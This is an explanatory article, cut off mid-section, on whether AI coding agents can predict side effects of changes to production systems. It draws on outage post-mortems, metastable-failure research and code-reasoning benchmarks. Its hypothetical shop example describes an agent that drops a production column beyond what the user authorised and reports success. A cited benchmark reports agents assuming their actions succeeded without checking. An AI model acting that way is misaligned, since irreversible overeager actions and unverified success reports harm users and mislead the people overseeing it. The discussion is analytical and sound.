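# Do AI agents foresee the side effects of changes to software systems they cannot observe?

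## What does it mean to change a system one cannot observe?

An AI coding agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and reads the result before choosing the next. Companies now let such agents edit program code, configuration and cloud infrastructure. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which the company's agent, Codex, wrote all of the roughly one million lines, including tests and documentation.

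A side effect is any effect of a software change beyond the one that someone asked for. The blast radius of a change or command is everything it can affect if it goes wrong. Agents have already caused harmful side effects in production, the live environment that serves real users and holds real data. Whether agents can foresee such effects depends partly on the models and partly on what anyone in the same position could know.

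### How an agent works on software

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a coding agent works. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text in the prompt to work from.

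Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps for handling a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent can open the project's files and recent history, and it can run any command that the user could run. It may therefore be able to change much more than it has observed. For example, if the user's terminal has access to the production database, the agent may have access too, even if it has read nothing about who else uses that database. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment, limits what the agent's commands can reach but does not let the agent observe more.

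The loop stops when the model judges the task complete. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the agent as handing back "something it believes works".

### A column that nobody seems to use

In a hypothetical case, an online shop keeps its customers in a database table with a column, `tax_code`, that dates from an old version of the site. A developer asks an agent to remove the column if the shop no longer needs it. The agent searches the shop's repository (the folder of source files with their history) and finds no program that uses `tax_code`. It writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, and runs the tests, which pass. It then applies the migration to production and reports success. At two in the morning, the finance team's billing job, a script in a different repository, requests `tax_code`, gets an error and stops, so no invoices go out. The agent's loop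 ended ten hours earlier, so the error never reaches its prompt.

The billing job is a hidden dependency, which is something that relies on the changed part but does not appear in the material the agent can read. Source code, configuration and documentation describe a system. The running system is the software, data, machines and people's routines in live use, including the traffic, the permissions in force, other teams' programs, and perhaps an accountant's weekly export of the customer table.

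Human engineers cannot directly observe the systems they change either. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Human cognitive work happens above the line* (2019) describes a "line of representation" between engineers and the system they operate. Engineers act on screens, dashboards and diagrams, and infer the rest ("You never, ever, see code run"). No two engineers have the same mental picture of the system, and the company wiki is never quite accurate. An experienced engineer at the shop might still remember that finance runs something at night. An agent has no such memory unless someone wrote it down where the agent can find it. Lopopolo writes that whatever Codex cannot access in context "effectively doesn't exist" for it, and gives chat threads and knowledge in people's heads as examples.

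The files can also be a poor guide to the team's own programs. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* warns that running GitLab processes copy the table structure when they start and depend on every column in it, even columns that no code refers to. GitLab's developers therefore remove a column over three releases. They make the application ignore it in the first, drop it in the second, and delete the ignore rule in the third. They expanded the explanation in response to a production incident, according to GitLab's *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*. In the shop's case, the website itself might have failed for a while, well before the billing job ran.

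### Four levels of sight

How much of this an agent could have found out depends on what it had in front of it.

| The agent sees | What this shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source files only | The team's own code, configuration and documentation | Live data and traffic, programs kept elsewhere, and whether the documents are still true |
| Files plus tests | How that code behaves in the cases someone wrote down | Cases nobody wrote down, and most outside programs |
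| A staging copy or a dry run | Effects on a copy, or a preview of a command's effects | Whatever the copy lacks or the preview does not track |
| Live telemetry | How the running system behaves and who uses it | Rare use, unrecorded use, and use that the agent has no permission to see |

An agent that has only the source files can attempt execution prediction, which means predicting from a program's code what it will do when run. It can also attempt change impact analysis, which means working out which parts of a program a change will affect. In the shop example, both correctly show that nothing in the repository reads the column, but they can't show whether anything outside it does. Files can also make unused data look used. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that finds and deletes unused data. If an engineer once committed a debugging script that mentions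 a type of data, SCARF counts the mention as a use and keeps the data, even if nobody has run the script since.

Tests catch a different class of error. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a repository with 242 tests, one of which fails because of a fault in date parsing. An agent changes the output of the parsing function, and the failing test passes. But other code also calls that function, and a neighbouring test that used to pass now fails. Behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it is called a regression. Running the full suite exposes this one because someone had written a test for the neighbouring behaviour. Nobody at the shop had written a test for finance's script, so the suite there still passes.

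Staging is a copy of production for testing, and it always differs from production in some ways. A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. Databases offer something close to a dry run. As PostgreSQL's *Dependency Tracking* explains, the PostgreSQL database system blocks a command to drop an object if other objects in the database depend on it, and the error message lists those objects. If the finance team had built its report as a view (a stored query inside the database), the agent would have seen the view's name in that error. A script on another machine isn't a database object, so it doesn't trigger the error. Even inside the database, PostgreSQL does not record which tables a function reads if the function's body is stored as plain text.

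The manual suggests running the plain command to see what a more forceful version would delete. This works as long as something blocks the command. If the only dependency is hidden, nothing blocks it, and the check deletes the column. Running the check on a staging copy is harmless, but also uninformative unless the copy has its own billing job and somebody waits until morning to see whether the job ran.

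Telemetry is the data that a running system emits. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides it into logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate) and traces (the path of one request through several services). Observability is how well one can work out the system's internal state from this data. Seeing telemetry from a test copy does not count as observing production. Lopopolo's team gave Codex logs, metrics and traces, but from an isolated copy of the application that they discarded after each task. Such data helps an agent find a slow start-up but would not reveal another team's script.

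For the shop, the relevant telemetry is a record of queries. PostgreSQL's *pg_stat_statements* documents an optional module that keeps one row for each distinct combination of user, database and query, with a count of executions. A row with the finance team's account, a query naming `tax_code` and a count of 30 would have shown that the team used the column. But the agent might not have been able to see that row. The module works only if an administrator loaded it when the server started, and only privileged accounts can read the text of other users' queries. By default the module holds 5,000 distinct statements and discards the least-executed ones when it runs out of room, so it could discard a query that runs once a night. And a query that selects every column would not mention `tax_code`.

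Meta combines several of these views. *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes how Meta supplements the map of dependencies in the source code with operational logs, which show whether anyone calls a given entry point at runtime. For data, Meta counts reads in production, excluding traffic from backup systems. When Meta's system, SCARF, finds neither code references nor reads, it notifies the responsible team, waits, and then blocks all access for a period before deleting anything, so that any user it missed gets an error while the data still exists. Meta removed 12.8 million types of data this way in one year. Engineers occasionally found uses that SCARF had missed.

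### Hidden state and belief

The agent cannot directly see the true state of the running system, *s*. It sees only an observation, *o*, which is everything in its prompt. The agent holds a belief P(*s* | *o*), the probability of each possible state given that observation, and picks a change *a*. The effect of the change, f(*s*, *a*), depends on the true state as well as the change. This framework is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and Ge and colleagues use it for coding agents.

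Two shops could have identical repositories even though only one has a billing job. The same migration would be harmless in the shop without the job and would stop the invoices in the other. Because the agent observes the same thing in both, it cannot work out which shop it is in, and can at best estimate the probability that the migration will stop the invoices.

Suppose that, among columns like this one, 10% have a reader outside the repository. (The numbers are invented.) A search of the repository comes back empty whether or not an outside reader exists, so the probability stays at 10%. Passing tests leave it there as well, and so does a staging copy without the billing job. Then the agent checks a month of query records and finds no reads. If such records miss a real reader one time in five, the probability falls to

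(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%.

A capable agent can still do better than a weak one. It can start from a better estimate of what a change will affect, since a column called `tax_code` should make it think of the finance department. It can also decide to look for more information.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested the two-worlds situation by giving fifteen open-weight models simulated office, travel and software tasks. In the twelve tasks that required changing something, the first attempt at the change returned an ambiguous status. The change had taken effect in the first hidden world but not in the second. The agents completed 67 of 180 runs in the first world and 14 of 180 in the second, compared with 70 of 180 when replies were normal. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached the ambiguous reply, the agent neither checked the state successfully nor retried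 successfully. The gap between the worlds is consistent with agents assuming success, which would be right in the first world and wrong in the second. The uncertainty was about the effect of the agent's own action, so this problem is related to the billing problem but not quite the same. Three of the fifteen models completed nothing even with full information from the start, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current agents.

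### Prediction and restraint

The agent must decide what to do as well as estimate the risk. Suppose the tidiness gained by removing the column is worth 1 unit, and a night without invoices does 500 units of harm. If the chance that removal stops the invoices is 10%, the expected harm is 50 units, and at 2% it is still 10. Dropping the column outright is a bad choice in both cases, and the agent can know this without knowing whether the billing job exists. It could first ask the developer, or block access to the column for a month.

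Failing to foresee a side effect is serious partly because rollback, returning a system to its state before a change, cannot always undo the damage. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can undo its file edits, but that its checkpoints do not cover actions on databases, APIs and deployments. In GitLab's example, the undo step for a dropped column adds the column back but does not restore its values.

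Ge and colleagues derive a bound on how much an agent's forecast errors can worsen its choices. Suppose an agent forecasts the outcome of each candidate action, scores the outcomes on a scale from 0 to *U*, and takes the action with the best expected score. If every forecast is within δ of the true distribution of outcomes in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the agent loses at most *U*√(2δ) in expected score compared with the best choice. When δ is 0.02, the maximum loss is a fifth of the scale.

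The guarantee holds only if the agent acts on its forecasts and its scores count the harm in question. In ANTE, the agent forecasts whether a check will pass and whether a command will exit cleanly. The shop's migration succeeds by that measure. The agent also states whether it trusts each forecast, but in the basic set-up it carries out the action whether or not it trusts the forecast.

This leaves two questions to ask of any evidence about agents: did the agent predict the effect, and did it act well given what it predicted? The outage at the shop doesn't settle either question, because several different agents could have caused it. One agent could have dropped the column because it believed the column was unused. That would be an honest mistake, a harmful step based on a false belief about the system. Another could have noted that finance might read the column and dropped it anyway. If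 the developer had asked only for a list of unused columns, dropping one would be an overeager action, a step that the agent takes to finish its task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. Query records might have stopped the first agent, but the second already knew that finance might read the column.

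## Why are side effects in running infrastructure hard for anyone to predict?

Engineers caused outages with ordinary changes long before they gave any of the work to agents. The *Introduction* to Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large services running, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* analyzes a sample of thousands of post-mortems (the reviews that engineers write after an outage) from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new program versions triggered 37% of the outages, configuration releases triggered 31%, and hardware triggered 2%.

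Both figures come from one company, and the share depends on what one counts. *Incidents*, a practitioner's analysis of outages at their workplace, also lists change as the most common trigger, but attributes only about a third of the total impact to it. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) ranks configuration errors as the top cause of cloud failures, ahead of overloads and network problems.

The risk that a single change causes an outage is much smaller than the share of outages that follow changes. *Learning from Change* (2026) covers 175,000 changes that a regulated company made to production in one year. About 2.4% of them, or eleven a day, triggered a serious incident, meaning one in the top two of five priority levels. The count leaves out minor incidents and any harm that nobody traced back to a change, so the true rate of unwanted effects was probably higher. A forecaster who predicted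 that no change would cause a serious incident would have been right about 97.6% of the time. An agent that caused a serious incident with one production change in fifty would be roughly level with this company's staff, if the changes were of similar difficulty.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Every change goes through automated testing, review and a trial release, but the company used to block all changes during major revenue events such as the holiday season, without predicting which ones would cause problems. These freezes reduced productivity too much, so the company has since moved to scoring the risk of changes.

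### What the files leave out

The billing job in the shop example had a hidden dependency on a column, but people also come to depend on behaviour that nobody designed. Hyrum's law holds that once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, documented or not. Suppose the shop's customer service happens to return customers in alphabetical order, and finance's script matches that list line by line against another alphabetical list. If an engineer makes the service faster and this changes the order, invoices go to the wrong people. The order was never documented, so no test checks it, and no program reports an error.

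Live settings also drift from the configuration files that describe them. Suppose checkout slows down one Friday night, and the on-call engineer raises the database connection limit from 100 to 300 in the cloud provider's web console. The limit in the configuration file is still 100, so a colleague reading the file can't tell that the live limit is now 300. When the colleague edits an unrelated line on Tuesday and applies the file, the limit drops back to 100, and checkout fails at the next busy hour.

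Repairs like Friday's are normal work. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a physician's short treatise on accidents in fields such as healthcare and power generation, argues that complex systems always contain several flaws and keep running because people continually adjust for them. These adjustments take skill, and some of it is lost whenever an experienced operator leaves.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which uses industrial plants as its main example, explains that operators keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions about the process rather than raw readings. They need time to build this picture, and some came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from automatic control has to act on minimal information. A coding agent starts a task in much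 the same position, although it can read the available records far faster than a person.

Bainbridge's best-known irony is that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the hardest cases with the least practice. Written procedures don't solve this problem, because they cannot cover every possibility and the company expects the operator to handle whatever they leave out.

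### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. In its worst outage since 2019, a change to database permissions stopped most of the network's core traffic for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The company uses ClickHouse, a database system that spreads each table over many machines. Users query a table in the `default` database, and ClickHouse collects the rows from underlying tables in another database, `r0`. Users already had implicit access to `r0`. At 11:05 UTC engineers deployed a change that made this access explicit, so that the system could apply limits and permissions to each user separately. As the engineers intended, users could now also see the `r0` tables in the catalogue, which lists the columns of every table.

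Cloudflare's bot-detection product generated a file from that catalogue every five minutes. Its query asked for the columns of one table by name, without specifying a database, and each column became an input to a machine-learning model. Under the new permissions the query also returned the columns from `r0`, and the list more than doubled. Cloudflare's systems copied the resulting file to every server in the network. The proxy software on those servers, which routes visitors' requests, set aside memory for at most 200 inputs. The file exceeded the limit, the code did not handle the resulting error, and the proxy crashed. (Normal use was about 60 inputs, so doubling alone would not have reached 200. The post-mortem does not explain the rest of the increase.)

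Visitors saw errors from 11:28. For customers on an older version of the proxy, every visitor instead received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned real people away.

The query, the limit and the missing error handling were all in code, and someone who had read the three together might have seen the danger. But an engineer changing permissions would have had no obvious reason to read a bot detector's memory settings. Searching the bot detector's query for `r0` would have found nothing, because the query didn't name a database. No source file could show how many rows the query would return, because that depended on the tables that existed in `r0` and on the permissions in force on whichever machine answered. Running the query under the new permissions would have given the number, but only someone who knew the query existed could have run it. Cloudflare attributes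 the missing filter to past assumptions that the catalogue would list only `default`, which is an example of Hyrum's law within one company.

Engineers had applied the permissions gradually, a standard way to limit the damage from a bad change. This did not help much, because the permissions affected a file that Cloudflare sends everywhere within minutes to keep up with bot operators' changing tactics. The gradual rollout also made diagnosis harder. Some machines had the new permissions and some did not, so successive files were good or bad by chance, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down as well. By 13:37, more than two hours in, the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger.

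Cook warns that knowing the outcome makes the events before it seem more salient than they were at the time, so the missing filter looks like a more obvious blunder now than it would have beforehand. Cook regards every action by a practitioner as a gamble, including those that turn out well. Cook also rejects the idea of a single root cause, because catastrophe takes several small failures that are harmless on their own. Cloudflare's case fits this description well, since the unfiltered query had worked until the permissions changed, and the limit of 200 had left ample room.

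### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services' outage in Northern Virginia began with no change by a person, as far as the company's account goes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* blames a latent defect in automation. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. The automation maintains its DNS records, which translate the service's name into the addresses of working machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the failure of one copy does not stop updates. That night the following happened:

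1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it, endpoint by endpoint. It met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. Another Enactor picked up the latest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. This faster Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. Meanwhile the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was by then out of date.
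5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. The regional name had no addresses left, and the inconsistent state stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan.

Connections began to fail at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and engineers had restored the records by 2:25 AM. Programmers call this defect a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. A careful reader of the code could have found the gap between the check and the write, but could not have learned from the code how long an Enactor might be delayed. AWS does not explain what slowed this one. The race was possible only because AWS ran several Enactors for resilience. Cook makes the related point that remedies added after accidents tend to make a system more tightly coupled and more complex, which creates new ways to fail.

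The disruption lasted until 2:20 PM, almost twelve hours after the DNS repair. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, has a manager program that holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through regular checks. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired while it was down. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting managers selectively, and by 5:28 AM every server had its lease again.

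Next, a backlog of network settings caused some new virtual machines to start without working connections. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, ran automatic health checks on targets that were not yet reachable and took healthy capacity out of service. The checks kept alternating between failure and success, which added load to the checking system. At 9:36 AM, engineers turned off the automatic removal.

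To foresee the collapse, someone would have needed to know whether the manager could renew the whole fleet's leases at once before they timed out. That depends on the number of servers and on how fast the manager works under a load it had perhaps never handled. AWS is now building a test of this recovery, which it could presumably have built earlier if someone had thought of the case.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

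Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, called such failures metastable because they persist after the original trigger has gone, and described them as "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict". Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. About 45% of the triggers were latent bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration. In more than half the incidents, automatic retries kept the failure going.

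Huang and colleagues give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out, clients retry them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying. Something similar happened on a small scale at Cloudflare. After engineers had restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the customer dashboard for most of an hour.

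Whether a change is dangerous can depend on how heavily the system is loaded at the time. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, operators can serve 3,000 a second. A change that empties the cache might be one line long and harmless at night, but at the daytime peak it would send the database ten times the load it can handle. Operators accept this risk because running without the cache would be far more expensive.

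In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) show that one setting can determine whether a server recovers from a surge in load. They simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5, from a client that gives up after 5 seconds and retries up to five times. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then lowered it again. The server recovered when its queue was limited to 35 requests, but with a limit of 150 it had still not recovered when the simulation ended, half an hour after the surge. The likely reason is the time a full queue takes to clear. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so answers arrive before the client gives up, but a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so the server spends its time on requests that the client has already abandoned and sent again. An engineer could therefore cause this failure by lengthening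 the queue to avoid rejecting customers, which would look like a sensible change.

A mathematical model predicted the outcome here, so such failures are predictable in principle. But the model requires the real system's timeouts, retry rules and service speeds, and its builders had to correct it against tests on real infrastructure. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, write that better understanding of past failures has "not yet transferred to analysis and prediction".

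Bainbridge noticed an older version of this problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Retries similarly hide a struggling server from users until they make up much of its load. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace the problem to interactions between components, in which each reacts to a shock by stabilizing itself and so destabilizes another. In their model of a retry storm, having the server handle original requests before retries can eliminate the failure. They also redesigned a program that manages servers for a large gaming platform and proved that it recovers from a specified class of shocks, without having to locate the fault first, which suggests that good design can partly replace foresight for known kinds of shock.

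### Why no tool can list every effect

Even if a company kept every program, setting and habit in one accurate repository, perfect change impact analysis would be impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If you add a line that reads the `tax_code` column to the end of a program that does not otherwise use it, removing the column breaks the combined program only if the original part finishes. A tool that could always determine whether the removal would break something could therefore also determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

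The theorem rules out a tool that is right about all programs, but a tool can still be useful, since most billing scripts plainly finish and real computers have finite memory. In practice, programs have so many possible states that tools have to approximate. A cautious tool flags everything that might be affected, so if a script assembles column names while it runs, the tool has to flag it for every column. A tool that relies on observed runs flags only what those runs touched, so it misses the job that runs once a year.

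Because most changes are harmless, false warnings can easily outnumber correct ones. In *Learning from Change*, 24 of every 1,000 changes caused a serious incident. If a tool caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would give about 22 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so more than four in five warnings would be wrong.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic health checks that monitor each change as it reaches production, because some defects appear only under production's load, data and dependencies. When the checks raised too many false alarms, engineers stopped investigating the alarms. A year's work cut the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Simply loosening the checks would not have solved the problem, because checks that are too loose miss real defects. KL and colleagues add that the most harmful regressions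 often cross from one service into another. Meta's system therefore also runs the checks of services whose past behaviour correlates with that of the changed service, even if the team making the change has never heard of them.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a component has 20 hidden dependents, and a change to it has an independent 2% chance of breaking each one. The chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. An engineer who correctly judges that each dependent is very probably safe would still cause a failure in about one in three such changes.

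However, dependents of the same system are rarely independent, because they share libraries, databases and assumptions. Suppose instead that nine in ten changes cannot break any of the 20 dependents, while the tenth has a 20% chance of breaking each one. Averaged over all changes, each dependent still has a 2% chance of breaking. The chance that something breaks falls to about 10%, but when something does break, about four dependents break on average instead of one. A team in this situation would see long periods without failures and then a large outage, and might well take those periods as evidence that its changes were safe.

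Cascades also violate the assumption, because one failure can cause the next. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, one cluster of servers is handling 1,000 requests a second when a second cluster fails. The first now receives 1,200 requests a second, becomes overloaded, and soon completes far fewer than 1,000. An estimate of the first cluster's risk based on its record on ordinary days would cover only times when the second cluster was running.

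## Can language models predict what a code change will do without running it?

Some side effects follow from the source code alone. Researchers can test whether a model foresees these by showing it the code, asking what will happen, and running the program to check. A model that does badly on such tests is unlikely to do better with effects that also depend on traffic, permissions or other teams' scripts.

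Suppose the online shop adds up each order with this function, which takes 2 off any item priced above 10:

```
def order_total(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 10:
            p = p - 2
        total = total + p
    return total
```

For prices of 8, 12 and 15, the total starts at 0. The 8 gets no discount, so the total becomes 8. The 12 is reduced to 10, which brings the total to 18, and the 15 is reduced to 13, so the function returns 31. Working out this result by reading the code is execution prediction. If an agent raises the threshold from 10 to 12, the item at 12 keeps its full price. The running total then goes from 8 to 20 to 33, and the same order costs 2 more. The edit changes the result only for some inputs. For an order of 8 and 15, the function returns 21 both before and after the edit.

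Change impact analysis is the task of finding which other code the edit affects. If a function in another file gives free shipping on totals above 32, this customer now gets free shipping, even though the shipping code hasn't changed. An impact analysis should list the shipping function but doesn't have to work out what it will return. To foresee the free shipping, an agent has to identify that function and calculate its result for this customer's total.

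### Following a program step by step

CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether models can predict the outputs or inputs of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a harder test with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. The models had the source code and an input, but no tools. In each case they had to predict the final output of a short run and of a longer run, as well as the values of certain variables during and just after a loop in the longer run. In one case the short run goes through the loop 5 times and the longer run 1,002 times.

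| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

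The strongest model's results are good, given that few programmers would try to trace a thousand loop iterations in their heads. Most of this ability depends on reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent that makes a quick edit with little reasoning therefore predicts much less accurately than the same model reasoning at length.

Accuracy fell on the longer inputs, but length may not be the only cause, because those inputs also changed which branches the program took and how long the answer was. The benchmark also includes 30 inputs to one optimization routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library. GPT-5.6 Sol or another model, in its best setting, correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about that routine, and none were answered correctly in the other six settings. This shows that scores can drop sharply, but one routine can't represent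 library code in general.

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real projects, where logic is spread over many files. It hid the expected value in a project's own unit tests and asked the models to fill it in. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 69.1% right on its first attempt, with the relevant files supplied. All the models did worse when the researchers rewrote the inputs and outputs but kept the logic the same, which suggests that they had partly memorized these public projects. These models are older than those in the table, so current ones would probably score higher.

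In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), agents judged whether two patches were equivalent without running the tests. Some of their errors came from guessing what a function did from its name instead of tracing its code.

### Tests, memory and time

Engineers usually care more about whether the tests will pass and whether the program will become slow than about its exact output. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (Bogomolov and Zharov, 2026) tests this kind of prediction. The paper uses "software world model" to mean whatever internal model of software behavior a person or an AI system reasons with, and calls it implicit if a language model picked it up from general training on code.

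The researchers took 435 cases from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from 12 Python projects and the developers' fixes. Each case has a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. The researchers ran these tests on both versions and recorded the outcome, the type of any error, the peak memory, the running time, and which functions and lines used the most memory and time. Twelve models then had to predict all of these results from the test and up to 500,000 characters of the project's code.

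| Model | Failing tests it predicted would fail | Its predictions of failure that were right | Average error, memory | Average error, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 98.7% | 5.4× | 4.9× |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 77.3% | 6.2× | 8.8× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.0% | 90.7% | 5.7× | 22× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 82.1% | 6.8× | 15× |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.5% | 95.9% | 3.7× | 3.8× |
| CWM | 21.0% | 63.6% | 10× | 65× |

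(The last two columns convert the published errors, which are on a logarithmic scale, into factors.)

Most of the models leaned heavily towards predicting that a test would pass. GPT-5.4 was nearly always right when it predicted a failure, but it missed three failures in four. Bogomolov and Zharov attribute this to models relying on what names and comments suggest the code should do, rather than on what its structure makes it do. This bias makes it harder to foresee unintended side effects, because these are things the code was not meant to do. GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.4, so this weakness may be shrinking fast.

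The resource predictions were poor for every model. With a 5× error, an engineer can't use a prediction to judge whether a job will take one minute or five. Every model included the slowest function, or the one that used the most memory, among its top five guesses in less than 20% of cases, and most of the functions and lines that the models listed never ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised the runs for these experiments, kept predicting about 20 minutes for runs that took from 7 minutes to 2 hours. Several of the failures in the previous section, such as the server queue that was too long to clear, depended on this sort of quantity.

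For ordinary bug fixes, weak execution prediction may not matter much. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin (2026) barred agents from running code while they repaired bugs. With commercial agents and leading models, the success rate was 1.25 percentage points lower than for agents that were free to run code, a difference that was not statistically significant. Between 81% and 100% of the failed repairs had passed the agent's own checks before failing the official ones. So when an agent had misunderstood the problem, running code usually didn't reveal the misunderstanding.

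Some evidence also links better prediction to better fixes. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), three models predicted which lines a test would run in a buggy program and in their own patched version. On the buggy program, GPT-5 and DeepSeek each scored 87% and Claude scored 75% when their patches went on to pass. When the patches failed, the three models' scores ranged from 71% to 82%. The gap is modest, and it might arise because some bugs are easier both to trace and to fix.

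### Learning the effects of edits from examples

In *Neural Change Prediction*, Plein, Zidane and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what an edit to a program will change, a slightly different task from predicting what the program does. They took 44 short Python functions, averaging 13 lines, and made thousands of small automatic edits (mutations) to them, such as swapping an operator or deleting a condition. They ran each edited function on test inputs and recorded how the output changed. Then they further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4.1 mini on these pairs of edits and effects.

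GPT-4.1 mini predicted the new output correctly 33.3% of the time without this training and 87.1% with it, or 84.3% if only the trained model's first answer counts. The trained model's accuracy rose to 95% when the dataset also included edits that made the program crash or run out of time. Such edits made up about 60% of the larger dataset, and the model identified 99% of them, so subtle changes in output were harder to predict. Accuracy was higher still, at 96.8%, on functions with two or three mutations at once, probably because there were far more examples to train on.

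These results are promising, but I don't expect them to carry over to production systems as they stand. The data came from repeatedly mutating the same few dozen functions, and the description suggests that the researchers split it by example rather than by function. If so, the model had already seen other edits to the functions it was tested on. The researchers also removed every mutation that had no effect on the output, whereas most edits a deployed agent makes have no unwanted effect, and the hard part is spotting the few that do. Finally, the method needs a program that one can safely run many times (about three million executions here), so it can't be used to learn the effects of dropping columns from a production database.

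Meta's Code World Model (CWM), the last model in the table above, learned from records of programs running. According to *Debugging code world models* (2026), each record lists the statements that ran and the values of the variables after each one, and the model learns to predict the next statement and the resulting values. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that adding these records to the training of a smaller version of CWM raised its score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score for fixing real bugs barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%, so learning to trace programs does not seem to be enough alone to make a model better at engineering. Bogomolov and Zharov also found that CWM's skill with short programs did not transfer to their larger projects.

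### Finding the code that a change affects

In execution prediction, the model can already see the code. In the free-shipping example, the agent must first find the shipping function, and the measured results for that step are much weaker.

Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, took 40 past changes from 14 open-source Java projects. For each change, two of the researchers separated by hand the "seed" edits, which were the point of the change, from the edits that the seeds made necessary. In one case, a developer replaced a simple counter with a counter object. The object had to be created before use, so the developer also had to edit the code that sets up the class.

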